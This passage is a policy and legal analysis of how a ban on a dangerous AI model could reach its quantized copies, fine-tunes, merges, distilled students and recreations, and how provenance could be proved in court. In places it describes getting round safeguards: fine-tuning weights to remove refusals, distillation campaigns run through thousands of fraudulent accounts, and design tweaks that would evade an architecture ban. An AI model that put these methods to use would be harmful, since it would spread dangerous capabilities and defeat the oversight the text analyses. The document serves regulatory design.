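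Nearly all of this would work for a descendant of M. The holder would apply, the model would stay prohibited in the meantime, and the holder would have to show that the model lacked the ability, not just that it refused to use it. The rule on safeguards matters even more here than in the EU, because anyone who has the weights can remove a refusal by fine-tuning.

For the same reason, a low score on a test of the dangerous skill should not be enough. The ability may still be in the weights in a form that a little training would bring back. An examiner would have to try to restore it, for instance by fine-tuning the model on relevant data with as much compute as C's maker used, and then test it again. Any capable model learns something from such training, so the examiner should compare the result with that of a similar model that does not descend from M. If the descendant regains the skill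 no faster than the unrelated model acquires it, M's weights no longer give anyone a head start, and the reason for treating the descendant differently no longer applies.

The examiner would also need M. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that testers can tell whether a harmful output comes from the original or from the modification. A ban would have to let a regulator or laboratory hold M for this purpose.

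Even a careful examiner can't guarantee that the ability won't return. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that sets a limit in advance on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The examiner can report only that certain attempts to restore the ability failed. Someone with better data or a better method might succeed later.

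Clearance should therefore apply to one set of weights, which the regulator could identify by its hash. Retraining changes the hash, which lets a model evade a list of banned files but would remove it from a list of permitted ones. The drawback is that harmless changes would also void the clearance. The regulator could exempt plain quantization, which Pacchiardi and colleagues expect to either reduce a model's performance or leave it unchanged, but further fine-tuning would require a new application.

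This would be expensive for small developers. Hacker and Holweg decided against a similar presumption for the EU, under which every fine-tune would count as substantial until tests showed otherwise, because many people who fine-tune models can't run such tests. A company with a valuable product built on M might pay for an examination, but a hobbyist would switch to a lawful model. Most of M's harmless descendants would stay illegal because nobody had enough reason to clear them.

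## Banning what was trained on a model's outputs

A ban on M and every model derived from its weights would not cover E, because E's maker trained it on M's text without using M's weights. Covering E requires a separate clause about outputs, which is harder to write because outputs spread more easily than weights. Weights pass from one model to another only if somebody copies them. But a popular model's outputs end up in emails, software and web pages, and later developers collect them without knowing what wrote them.

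### How a student learns from a teacher

To write a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. In the form of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student trains on the probabilities themselves. At each step the training program computes a loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]

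Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens have more effect on the loss.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". M gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, while the student gives 0.5 to each. The loss is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.368.

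Outsiders rarely see these probabilities. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reports knowing of no evidence that the companies accused of distilling American models have obtained them. They train on the text instead, and the loss is then −ln q for whichever token the teacher wrote. M writes "Canberra" nine times in ten, so the student needs many samples to learn what the probabilities would have shown at once. Averaged over those samples, the loss is 0.693, which is the earlier 0.368 plus 0.325. The 0.325 depends only on M, so reducing this loss also reduces the earlier one, and with enough text the student learns the same thing. Developers train on human-written text in the same way, so nothing in the method marks it as distillation.

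A developer can also use M to train a model without training on text M wrote. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers who use a stronger model to filter errors out of their training data, or to grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. A clause that covered only models "trained on M's outputs" might cover the use of grades, since a grade is a kind of output, but applying it to human-written text that M had only selected would strain the wording.

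### What students gain

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The sign of distillation was tens of thousands of variations on a prompt that could look harmless by itself, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

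CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or 15 to 40% of the text that E's maker used. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model. If the three laboratories had divided the extracted text equally, each would have received 8 to 21 times that amount, although CNAS concludes that the text would exceed it by orders of magnitude even when divided. The shares were far from equal. If the exchanges were all about the same length, MiniMax took at least 118 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.6 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

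Nobody outside these companies knows how much the text helped them. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, to find out. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies have not released. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into skills that sell.

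CNAS still considers the evidence sufficient to act on. It cites small experiments in which Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved scores on specific benchmarks, and it argues that competitive companies would be unlikely to run such campaigns if they gained nothing. The campaigns show that the companies expected a benefit, but not how large it was. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek took far less than the other two and still makes some of China's most powerful models.

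Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model is entering a new field, where a few good answers from a stronger model can get training started (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). The developer then has much other work to do, and Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's final ability. Training on a smaller model's outputs often works better than training on the strongest model's, and open projects have struggled to update their training methods to use the strongest models.

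Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reviewed older experiments and concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten, though they caution that most of the experiments were not designed to measure this. E's maker used 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train it. With a tenfold saving, E would be about as able as a model trained normally with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still only 1/600 of the compute used to train M. E is therefore unlikely to match M in general, but it could come much closer on one skill because, as CNAS notes, a developer can choose which skills to extract by choosing the prompts.

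Anthropic expects students of this kind to lack their teachers' safeguards. A student learns to refuse requests only from examples of refusals, and someone collecting useful answers would throw those away. A company may also screen requests with a separate program, which a student can't learn from the model's answers. Less useful habits do carry over. For example, some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text.

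### Whose compute counts

Several laws and proposals try to cover students by counting compute or its cost. The result for E depends heavily on what they count. Assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, so that a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP:

| Step | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training E | 4.8 × 10²² | 33,000 | $67,000 |
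| Generating E's training text with M | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Training M | 3 × 10²⁶ | 208 million | $417 million |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires the largest developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the original definition of a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train at a compute cost above $100 million, or a student of such a model whose own compute cost exceeded $5 million. M qualifies. E qualifies only if its compute cost includes generating the text it was trained on, which brings the total to about $5.6 million. Its training alone costs $67,000.

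Even then, the act only narrowly covers E. I assumed that an H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 40% of its peak speed, while the European Commission uses 50% in its worked examples. At 50%, generating the text and training E would cost $4.5 million together, and E would fall outside the act again.

The definition of distillation caused further problems. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, distillation had to use a "supervised learning technique" and produce a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Using M to grade answers during reinforcement learning is not supervised learning. E is unlikely to be equivalent to M, and lawyers could dispute whether it is "similar". The word "smaller" also excluded any student as large as its teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a teacher need not be bigger than its student, and that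 a developer can even use an earlier version of a model to teach a later one.

The act's duties also fell only on developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so someone who had spent only the $5.6 million for E would have had none. The distillation clause was mainly a way to stop a large company from escaping its duties by selling a small student in place of the large model. It would have done little about an outsider who copied M.

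New York removed the distillation clause in March 2026, and its definition now refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not to distillation. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Hochul had signed the original act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and most of the changes align it with California's SB 53. Cooley reports no specific objection to the distillation clause.

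SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, has no distillation clause either. Curl (2025) suggests in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Otherwise a company could train a large model, distil it, and sell a student that is nearly as good but below the threshold. E's total would be just over 3 × 10²⁶ operations, almost all of it from M. Curl concedes that this rule would be hard to apply, because developers don't always disclose their compute. Alibaba, for example, has not disclosed it for Qwen.

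Pistillo and Villalobos offer two solutions to the same problem. One is to regulate every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This covers E, as well as cases where a company trained the teacher in secret and never sold it. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for students, to match the estimated reduction in compute. An American threshold of 10²⁶ would become 10²⁵, and E would stay below it even if the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs were counted. Europe's would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, and E would exceed it only if that compute were counted.

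Pistillo and Villalobos argue that enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ operations at the time. But those organisations are the possible teachers, and there could be thousands of students. They mention one student, Orca, which a team of six trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Under the Commission's guidelines for the EU, part of E's history counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The provider must include the compute used to generate any training text that is not public, even text it then discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher. It also need not count the compute used to generate public text, because it may be impossible to tell that text from other public text.

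E's total under this rule is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold of 10²⁵. If its maker had generated 2.5 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion, the total would pass the threshold and the law would presume that E posed systemic risk. On a literal reading, the maker could then reduce the total to 4.8 × 10²² by publishing the text, which would also make it easier for others to copy M. The Commission's treatment of E is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of merges, because the maker of a model that is one-fifth M has to count all of M's training compute, while the maker of a student that learned everything from M counts none of it.

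These rules decide who has to write reports and manage risks. A rough measure of compute may be good enough for that, but it is a poor way to decide who may hold E. Once the trillion tokens exist, anyone who has them can train another E for $67,000, even if nobody has a copy of M any more. A ban that covered students but not the text generated to train them would leave people able to make new students cheaply.

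### Banning the extraction

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill, would punish the people who take the outputs. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the attacker get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose of the extraction from the volume, timing and structure of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, or their fit with another model's development schedule.

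As introduced in April 2026, the bill would have the government publish a list of foreign attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill from October would have the government develop guidance on distillation attacks and bring the industry together on cyber defence, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

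The House bill has no rule about the student model itself, so it would not forbid an American to download a model made through an attack. Sanctions could still make the model hard to use. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports the bill, acknowledges that freezing a Chinese laboratory's property would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on its open models.

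The bill would also be a poor template for a ban on M because it is meant to protect the teacher's owner. It excludes training that the owner has authorised, and it covers only closed models with American owners. If M's developer had sold the trillion tokens to E's maker under a contract, the bill would not have treated the training as an attack, but E would be just as dangerous. A ban should therefore apply whether or not the developer consented.

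Critics want the bill to be narrower. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects to basing sanctions on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. For sanctions, Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Maldonado would also protect academic and security research and make the government publish a summary of the evidence against anyone it lists. In response to worries about evidence, Just Security argues that the bill would improve on current practice because the government would have to investigate each laboratory and report to Congress, whereas the debate has so far relied on the American companies' accounts. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the objection to terms of service.

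Sokhansanj doubts that distillation is theft, because copyright does not protect text that no human wrote, and outputs that any customer can buy are hardly trade secrets. Sokhansanj would target false accounts and evasion of access controls, and would have the government study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before restricting it further. CNAS replies that policymakers can't wait for complete information. I think Sokhansanj is right that the government should test this before imposing a ban, since an examiner can test the finished student model for the dangerous skill. The property argument matters less, because a legislature can prohibit what people make from M's outputs even if no one owns those outputs.

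### Rules that reach the student

The BigScience RAIL licence, which an international research project wrote in 2022 for its open language model BLOOM, does apply to student models. Its definition of a derivative includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. It gives distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to pass on the licence's restrictions on use. E would be a derivative of M under this wording, although engineers would not ordinarily call it one.

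A licence binds only the people who accept it, so BigScience's licence would not bind a developer who found BLOOM's output on a website. A statute would not have this limit. For a drafter, the most useful part of the RAIL definition is the requirement that the transfer be meant to make the new model perform similarly, which excludes people who train on M's output by accident.

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models in a few cases. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over its use of users' photos for face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The order applied regardless of how much any photo had contributed to the models or whether the models still contained anything recognisable.

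This is a precedent for prohibiting a model because of what its maker trained it on. But the order applied to one company, which had been accused of specific conduct and knew which models it had trained on which photos. A general ban on M's students would apply to people who had never dealt with M and had no record of what those models were trained on.

### Web text, small samples and students of students

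If M was popular before the ban, the web contains a lot of its text. Suppose a developer who has never used M collects 25 trillion tokens of web text, and M wrote 0.1% of them. The developer has trained on 25 billion tokens from M, at least seven times what DeepSeek probably took from Claude on purpose. A limit on the number of tokens low enough to prohibit deliberate distillation on that scale would therefore also prohibit this developer's model. A limit on M's share of the training data has the same problem, because a deliberate distiller may use M only for the last stage of training. Two billion tokens from M in a total of 15 trillion is about 0.01%, well below the first developer's 0.1%.

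A small amount of output can also matter. Suppose someone asks M for 500 worked solutions in the field that made it dangerous, at 5,000 tokens each. Writing them takes 10¹⁹ FLOP and costs about $14. If the student is already a capable model, these examples might be what it needs to get started in that field, as Lambert describes. Someone else might train a model on 500 polite replies to customers, and that model would learn nothing dangerous from them. Any minimum amount that exempts the replies also exempts the solutions.

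A test based on purpose separates these cases better. A ban could cover anyone who trains a model on M's outputs in order to give it the abilities for which the legislature banned M. That would cover training on the 500 solutions, but not on the customer replies or the web text. It would also leave out a student trained on a trillion tokens of M's translations, which seems right. Prosecutors could infer purpose from the kinds of evidence in the House bill, such as a concentration of prompts on one skill. But the ban would miss a developer who copies a dangerous ability without aiming to, which may happen if, for instance, the developer buys a large set of M's answers because it was cheap.

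A knowledge requirement would cover that buyer, but it has to specify that the developer knew M had generated, graded or selected the particular dataset. A ban on "knowingly training on M's outputs" would cover nearly everyone who trains a language model, because every developer knows that web text contains some of those outputs. The law could accept proof of either purpose or knowledge. In that case, a developer who knew where the dataset came from but had no dangerous purpose should be liable only if the student turned out to have the prohibited ability.

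This rule is more lenient than the one for models that inherit M's weights, which a ban could prohibit until their holders prove that the ability is gone. I think the difference is justified because C started with everything M could do, while a student has only what its maker chose to teach it. The government should therefore have to show that a student has the dangerous ability.

CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. If the ban covers only students trained directly on M's outputs, developers can avoid it by training on E's outputs instead. Extending the ban to every later generation will eventually catch developers who have never heard of M, and there is no figure, like the one-fifth share in a merge, to show how much of M is left. A workable compromise is to cover one generation at a time.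 Once a regulator has found that E has the prohibited ability, it adds E to the list of banned models, and training on E's outputs becomes an offence too. This would give developers fair warning, though the regulator would need to make separate findings about students that others had trained on E's outputs before the listing.

All of this depends on how somebody made the model, and E's file doesn't record that. The prompts are in the logs of whoever ran M, and the training data is on the computers of E's maker, who can delete it.

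## Proving where a model came from

To convict someone of holding a descendant or student of M, a prosecutor has to prove how the file was made. Hash matching can prove this only for A. For B to E, the evidence can be a developer's statement, training records, a comparison of the weights, or a statistical test on the model's outputs.

### Declarations and training records

The simplest proof of a model's origin is an admission by its developer. Cursor sells its coding model, Composer 2, under its own name. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports congressional investigators' finding that the public learned of the model's Chinese base only when an independent developer recognised it. Cursor acknowledges in a technical report that it built Composer 2 by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further on code. A court could find from that technical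 report alone that Composer 2 descends from Kimi.

A declaration that leaves M out proves much less. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, so lawful models often have no declaration. Someone who fine-tunes a model may also omit M honestly, because they may not know what the model descends from.

Training records are better evidence. During a long run, developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A run that starts from random weights leaves early checkpoints that can barely produce a sentence, and a log that shows the error falling over weeks. C's first checkpoint would already be as capable as M. For B and D, the whole record might be a short script that names the input files. E's record would be the prompts and the trillion tokens of text.

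The South Korean company Upstage used records like these to clear itself. It was a contestant in a Ministry of Science and ICT competition to develop "sovereign" AI models that do not depend on foreign ones. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a startup, publicly accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. The company presented its training logs and checkpoints at a public session, and the accuser apologised. The accusation relied on a comparison of weights, which is usually the strongest evidence of descent but was misleading in this case.

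### Comparing weights

An examiner who has both models can treat the weights of each as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is a weight in one model and bᵢ is the corresponding weight in the other. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of N numbers scattered around zero score close to 0, typically within about 1/√N, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for M's 2 trillion weights.

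If quantization changes B's weights by about 10% of their usual size, B's similarity to M is still 0.995. The same is true of C if fine-tuning changed its weights by that much. D is one-fifth M. If the rest came from a single unrelated model with weights of similar size, D's similarity to M is 0.24, more than 300,000 times the chance level. Developers more often merge models that share a base, which would raise the similarity. Real weights are less regular than this calculation assumes, so the examiner should measure the chance level on models known to be unrelated. Even so, a court could treat a result like D's as close to conclusive.

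The descent rule covers every descendant of M, however remote, but this kind of proof fails for very remote ones. A model that is one ten-millionth M would score about 10⁻⁷, which is below the chance level, so no one could prove its descent from the weights.

E's layers have different sizes from M's, so its weights have no counterparts in M to compare them with.

The accusation against Upstage went wrong because it relied on a small, unusual group of weights, the scaling factors in the model's normalisation layers. These layers keep the numbers passing through a network in a stable range. Developers usually start the scaling factors at 1, and training moves them only moderately. If they end up scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two unrelated models will have a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.99. Anyone who expects unrelated models to score 0 could mistake that for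 proof of copying.

A dispute over Huawei's Pangu model raised a similar problem. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the weights in the attention mechanism were spread in each layer, and compared how this spread changed across the layers of the two models. The correlation was 0.927, and the group concluded that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had developed the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

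The correlation doesn't establish where the model came from. Measuring one spread per layer reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, and two series that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin. A court would need to know how often unrelated models score as high as 0.927. Huawei's training records would be better evidence, but an outside accuser can't obtain them.

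In another Korean case, the contestant admitted the reuse but disputed its significance. The ministry excluded Naver Cloud from the competition in January 2026 because its model used weights from Qwen's vision encoder, the component that converts images into numbers a language model can process. Naver replied that the core of the model was its own. The ministry said contestants could use open-source technology, but a model could count as independent only if its developer had at least reset the weights and trained them itself.

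"From scratch" here refers to where the weights started, not whether the design is original. F and G would qualify, but A to D would not. E would also qualify if its maker started from random numbers, even though everything it learned came from M. Naver lost its place in a competition for state support, but a criminal ban that treated one reused component the same way would have much harsher consequences.

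### Testing outputs

If a model runs behind a web service, an examiner may be able to see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The examiner sends the same short random prompts to the suspected model and its possible parent, and records how often both give the same next token. The prompts avoid predictable phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly any model would continue the same way.

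The examiner then repeats the comparison with control models, which are similar in kind to the possible parent but unrelated to the suspect. The examiner concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with every control. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The gap is more than five times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to result from the random choice of prompts.

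Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. It identified 80 to 90% of the true descendants, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were true descendants. They warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship and that two models trained on similar data can resemble each other without one descending from the other. They mainly assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's origin. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, one five-hundredth of M's size, so the error rates may be different for M.

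*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for image generators that someone may have altered with an adapter. Each model generates several images from the same prompt. The test then estimates each image's "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent ways the image could vary and still look like that model's work. The spread of these estimates is the model's signature.

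The test perfectly separated the unmodified base model from its adapted versions. It was less good at separating these models from unrelated ones. A related model looked closer to the base than an unrelated one did in 85.5% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Cheung and colleagues used only five adapters and five unrelated models. A test that clears all five unrelated models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an examiner would have to test about 3,000 unrelated models with no false alarms. Before accepting any claim of near-perfect accuracy, a court should ask how many unrelated models were tested.

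A match on outputs is especially hard to interpret for E. A student model learns to answer like its teacher, so E may well agree with M more often than the controls do. That agreement would not show whether E inherited M's weights, learned from text M generated, or trained on much of the same data. The distinction matters if the law treats students more leniently than descendants.

Documents can be more useful. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for evidence that developers were training on American models' outputs (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A job advertisement can give investigators a reason to ask for the training data, though it can't prove what went into a particular model.

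| Evidence | B, quantized copy | C, fine-tune | D, merge | E, student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training records | conversion script | first checkpoint matches M | list of merged files | prompts and training text |
| Weight comparison | near-certain match | near-certain match | partial but clear match | nothing to compare |
| Output test | strong match | probable match | uncertain | resemblance with several possible causes |

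### What a match is worth

Suppose a regulator tests all 2 million models on a hosting site, of which 500 descend from M. The test finds 99% of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models. It produces 495 true matches and about 2,000 false ones, because there are so many other models. A flagged model therefore has about a 20% chance of descending from M. A prosecutor could correctly tell a jury that the test wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand, but the jury might wrongly conclude that the defendant's model had only a one in a thousand chance of being lawful.

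Current output tests are probably much less accurate than this. At the better end of both ranges that Nikolić and colleagues report, the test would have wrongly flagged 4.7% of the unrelated models if half the models they tested were true descendants. On the hosting site, it would produce 450 true matches and about 95,000 false ones, so only about one in 200 flagged models would descend from M.

American police need probable cause for a search warrant, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The court has declined to set a percentage. A 20% chance might satisfy some judges, but acting on every match would mean searching about 2,000 people with lawful models. The regulator also doesn't need to enter anyone's home, because the site already has the weights and the regulator can compare them directly with M's. For a model behind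 a web service, a match could justify an order to preserve the weights and hand over a copy for comparison.

Seizing a model or ordering a company to stop using it should require stronger evidence than ordering that it be copied. Copying preserves the evidence and leaves the business running, but removing a model can be expensive. Constantin reports that DoorDash told the congressional investigators that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

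A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applying another test with the same error rates to the 2,495 flagged models would leave 490 true matches and 2 false ones. But two output tests may be wrong about the same models for the same reason, such as shared training data. If half of the first test's false matches recurred, 1,000 would remain, and a match would still have only a 33% chance of being right. A comparison of weights is a better second test because it uses different evidence.

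A match on the same output test is far more persuasive when investigators already have a reason to suspect a particular model. Suppose a former employee's testimony makes it 50% likely that a company built its model from M. If the test detects 99% of models built from M and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models, a match would raise this probability to 99.9%. Courts should therefore ask how investigators found the model as well as how accurate the test was.

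### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months the committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined the models' origin, data and training, and whether developers had distilled them without permission.

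The committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. One reason is that anyone can download the weights without dealing with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees noted that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families but counted only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run.

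In the report's foreword, the chairmen describe a model that someone can download, adapt, rename and pass into other products, each of which carries "the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". They consider such a model far harder to trace than the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. The committees' examples include Composer 2 and Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen, so their concern extended to models that an American company had trained further.

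That is close to a descent rule with no cut-off. It makes sense for an investigation into dependence on Chinese suppliers, but a criminal ban would also need a way to exempt harmless descendants.

The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), they include a standard for establishing where models come from, an "AI bill of materials", and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban would also cover federal systems and have a narrow waiver process.

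A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have published voluntary guidance on the minimum elements of an AI version. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes this version as extending the list to risks from models' provenance and training data. According to a 2025 CISA notice cited by TechInformed, no statute, regulation or binding government-wide policy required federal agencies to obtain software bills of materials.

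The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Officials see this as a way to discourage such use without restricting it. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, instead proposes binding requirements for sites that host models, including documentation of where each model came from.

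Rules for hosting sites would probably help a ban on M more, because they would create a record before a model spreads. A company can only list what its suppliers disclose, so a customer of Cursor would have learned about Kimi only if Cursor had named it. A required declaration also gives prosecutors something easier to prove than descent from M. If a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch but its weights match M's, the false statement can itself be an offence.

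### Who has to prove descent

In an American criminal trial, the government must prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt. If the offence is possessing a descendant of M, the government must prove descent to that standard. Deleted logs make this harder, but the government can usually rely on the weights for B, C and D. It also has better access to M for comparison, because once M is illegal, a regulator or an authorised laboratory may have the only lawful copy.

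Requiring the holder to prove that a model does not descend from M would be unfair for the same reason. Someone who downloaded a model has no training records and can't lawfully get M to compare it with. They could submit the model to the regulator, but then the regulator would have to do the proving. It would be more reasonable to make the holder prove that a dangerous ability is gone, but only after the government has proved that the model descends from M.

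A legislature could instead presume descent when records are missing. The US Supreme Court considered a comparable presumption in *Turner v. United States* (1970), which involved a law that let juries infer from possession of a drug that it had been smuggled into the country and that the holder knew this. The court accepted the inference for heroin because almost none was made in the United States. It rejected the inference for cocaine because US manufacturers lawfully produced much more of it than smugglers brought in.

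Models with missing records are much more like the cocaine. If a third of the 2 million hosted models have no model card, that is about 660,000 models. Even if all 500 descendants of M were among them, only about one in 1,300 would descend from M.

A match combined with missing records is stronger evidence than a match alone, but it is still too weak to prove descent. Suppose 90% of the 495 correctly flagged models lack records, as do a third of the 2,000 wrongly flagged ones. That leaves about 445 descendants and 660 unrelated models, so a flagged model without records has a 40% chance of descending from M. This would not meet even the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it could reasonably justify a hosting site suspending downloads while an examiner compares the weights.

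The law could require people who train, merge or publish models, but not those who only download them, to keep records of where their models came from, because they are in a position to do so. Failing to keep these records could be a separate, lesser offence, which the government could prosecute without proving that the model came from M. Hobbyists would need a simple way to comply, such as a form generated by the software they already use.

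Records matter most for E, because examining its weights reveals nothing about M. But E's maker may have deleted the training data. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them out of a lawsuit, American civil courts can let the jury assume that the records were unfavourable to that party. A regulator could use a similar rule when deciding whether to list E, but a conviction should require evidence of what E's maker trained it on.

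Good records can also clear a model that looks suspicious. F behaves much like M, so an output test might well flag it. F's maker could respond with checkpoints going back to F's random initial weights and a training dataset that contains none of M's outputs. Under a ban based only on lineage, these records would be a complete defence, even though F can do nearly everything M can.

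## Banning a design or a published recipe

No lineage test covers F, which was trained by running M's published recipe again. To cover F, a drafter would have to describe M by its architecture or its training recipe.

The one real advantage of an architecture test is that anyone who downloads an open model can usually apply it. Open models usually come with a short configuration file that gives the number of layers, their sizes and a few dozen other settings, which can be compared with a description in a statute. A statute that gave M's exact architecture would cover F. It would also cover A to D, because quantization, fine-tuning and averaging don't change the architecture. It would miss E, which has 250 times fewer parameters than M, and G.

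### Models that share a design

The problem is that developers copy each other's designs. Before Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, it tested many variations on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. None beat the original and the best only tied with it, according to Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on K2. The company therefore kept DeepSeek's design and changed four settings. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*, a software module for K2, gives the same number of layers and the same width as DeepSeek's own configuration file:

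| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers passed from layer to layer, per token) | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts (blocks of weights, of which each token uses a few) | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Groups of experts | 8 | 1 |

A ban on DeepSeek-V3's exact configuration would not have covered K2. A broader ban would have to specify how many experts or attention heads could differ. Liu's account also suggests that a developer could evade a ban while losing little performance by switching to one of the designs that tied with DeepSeek-V3's.

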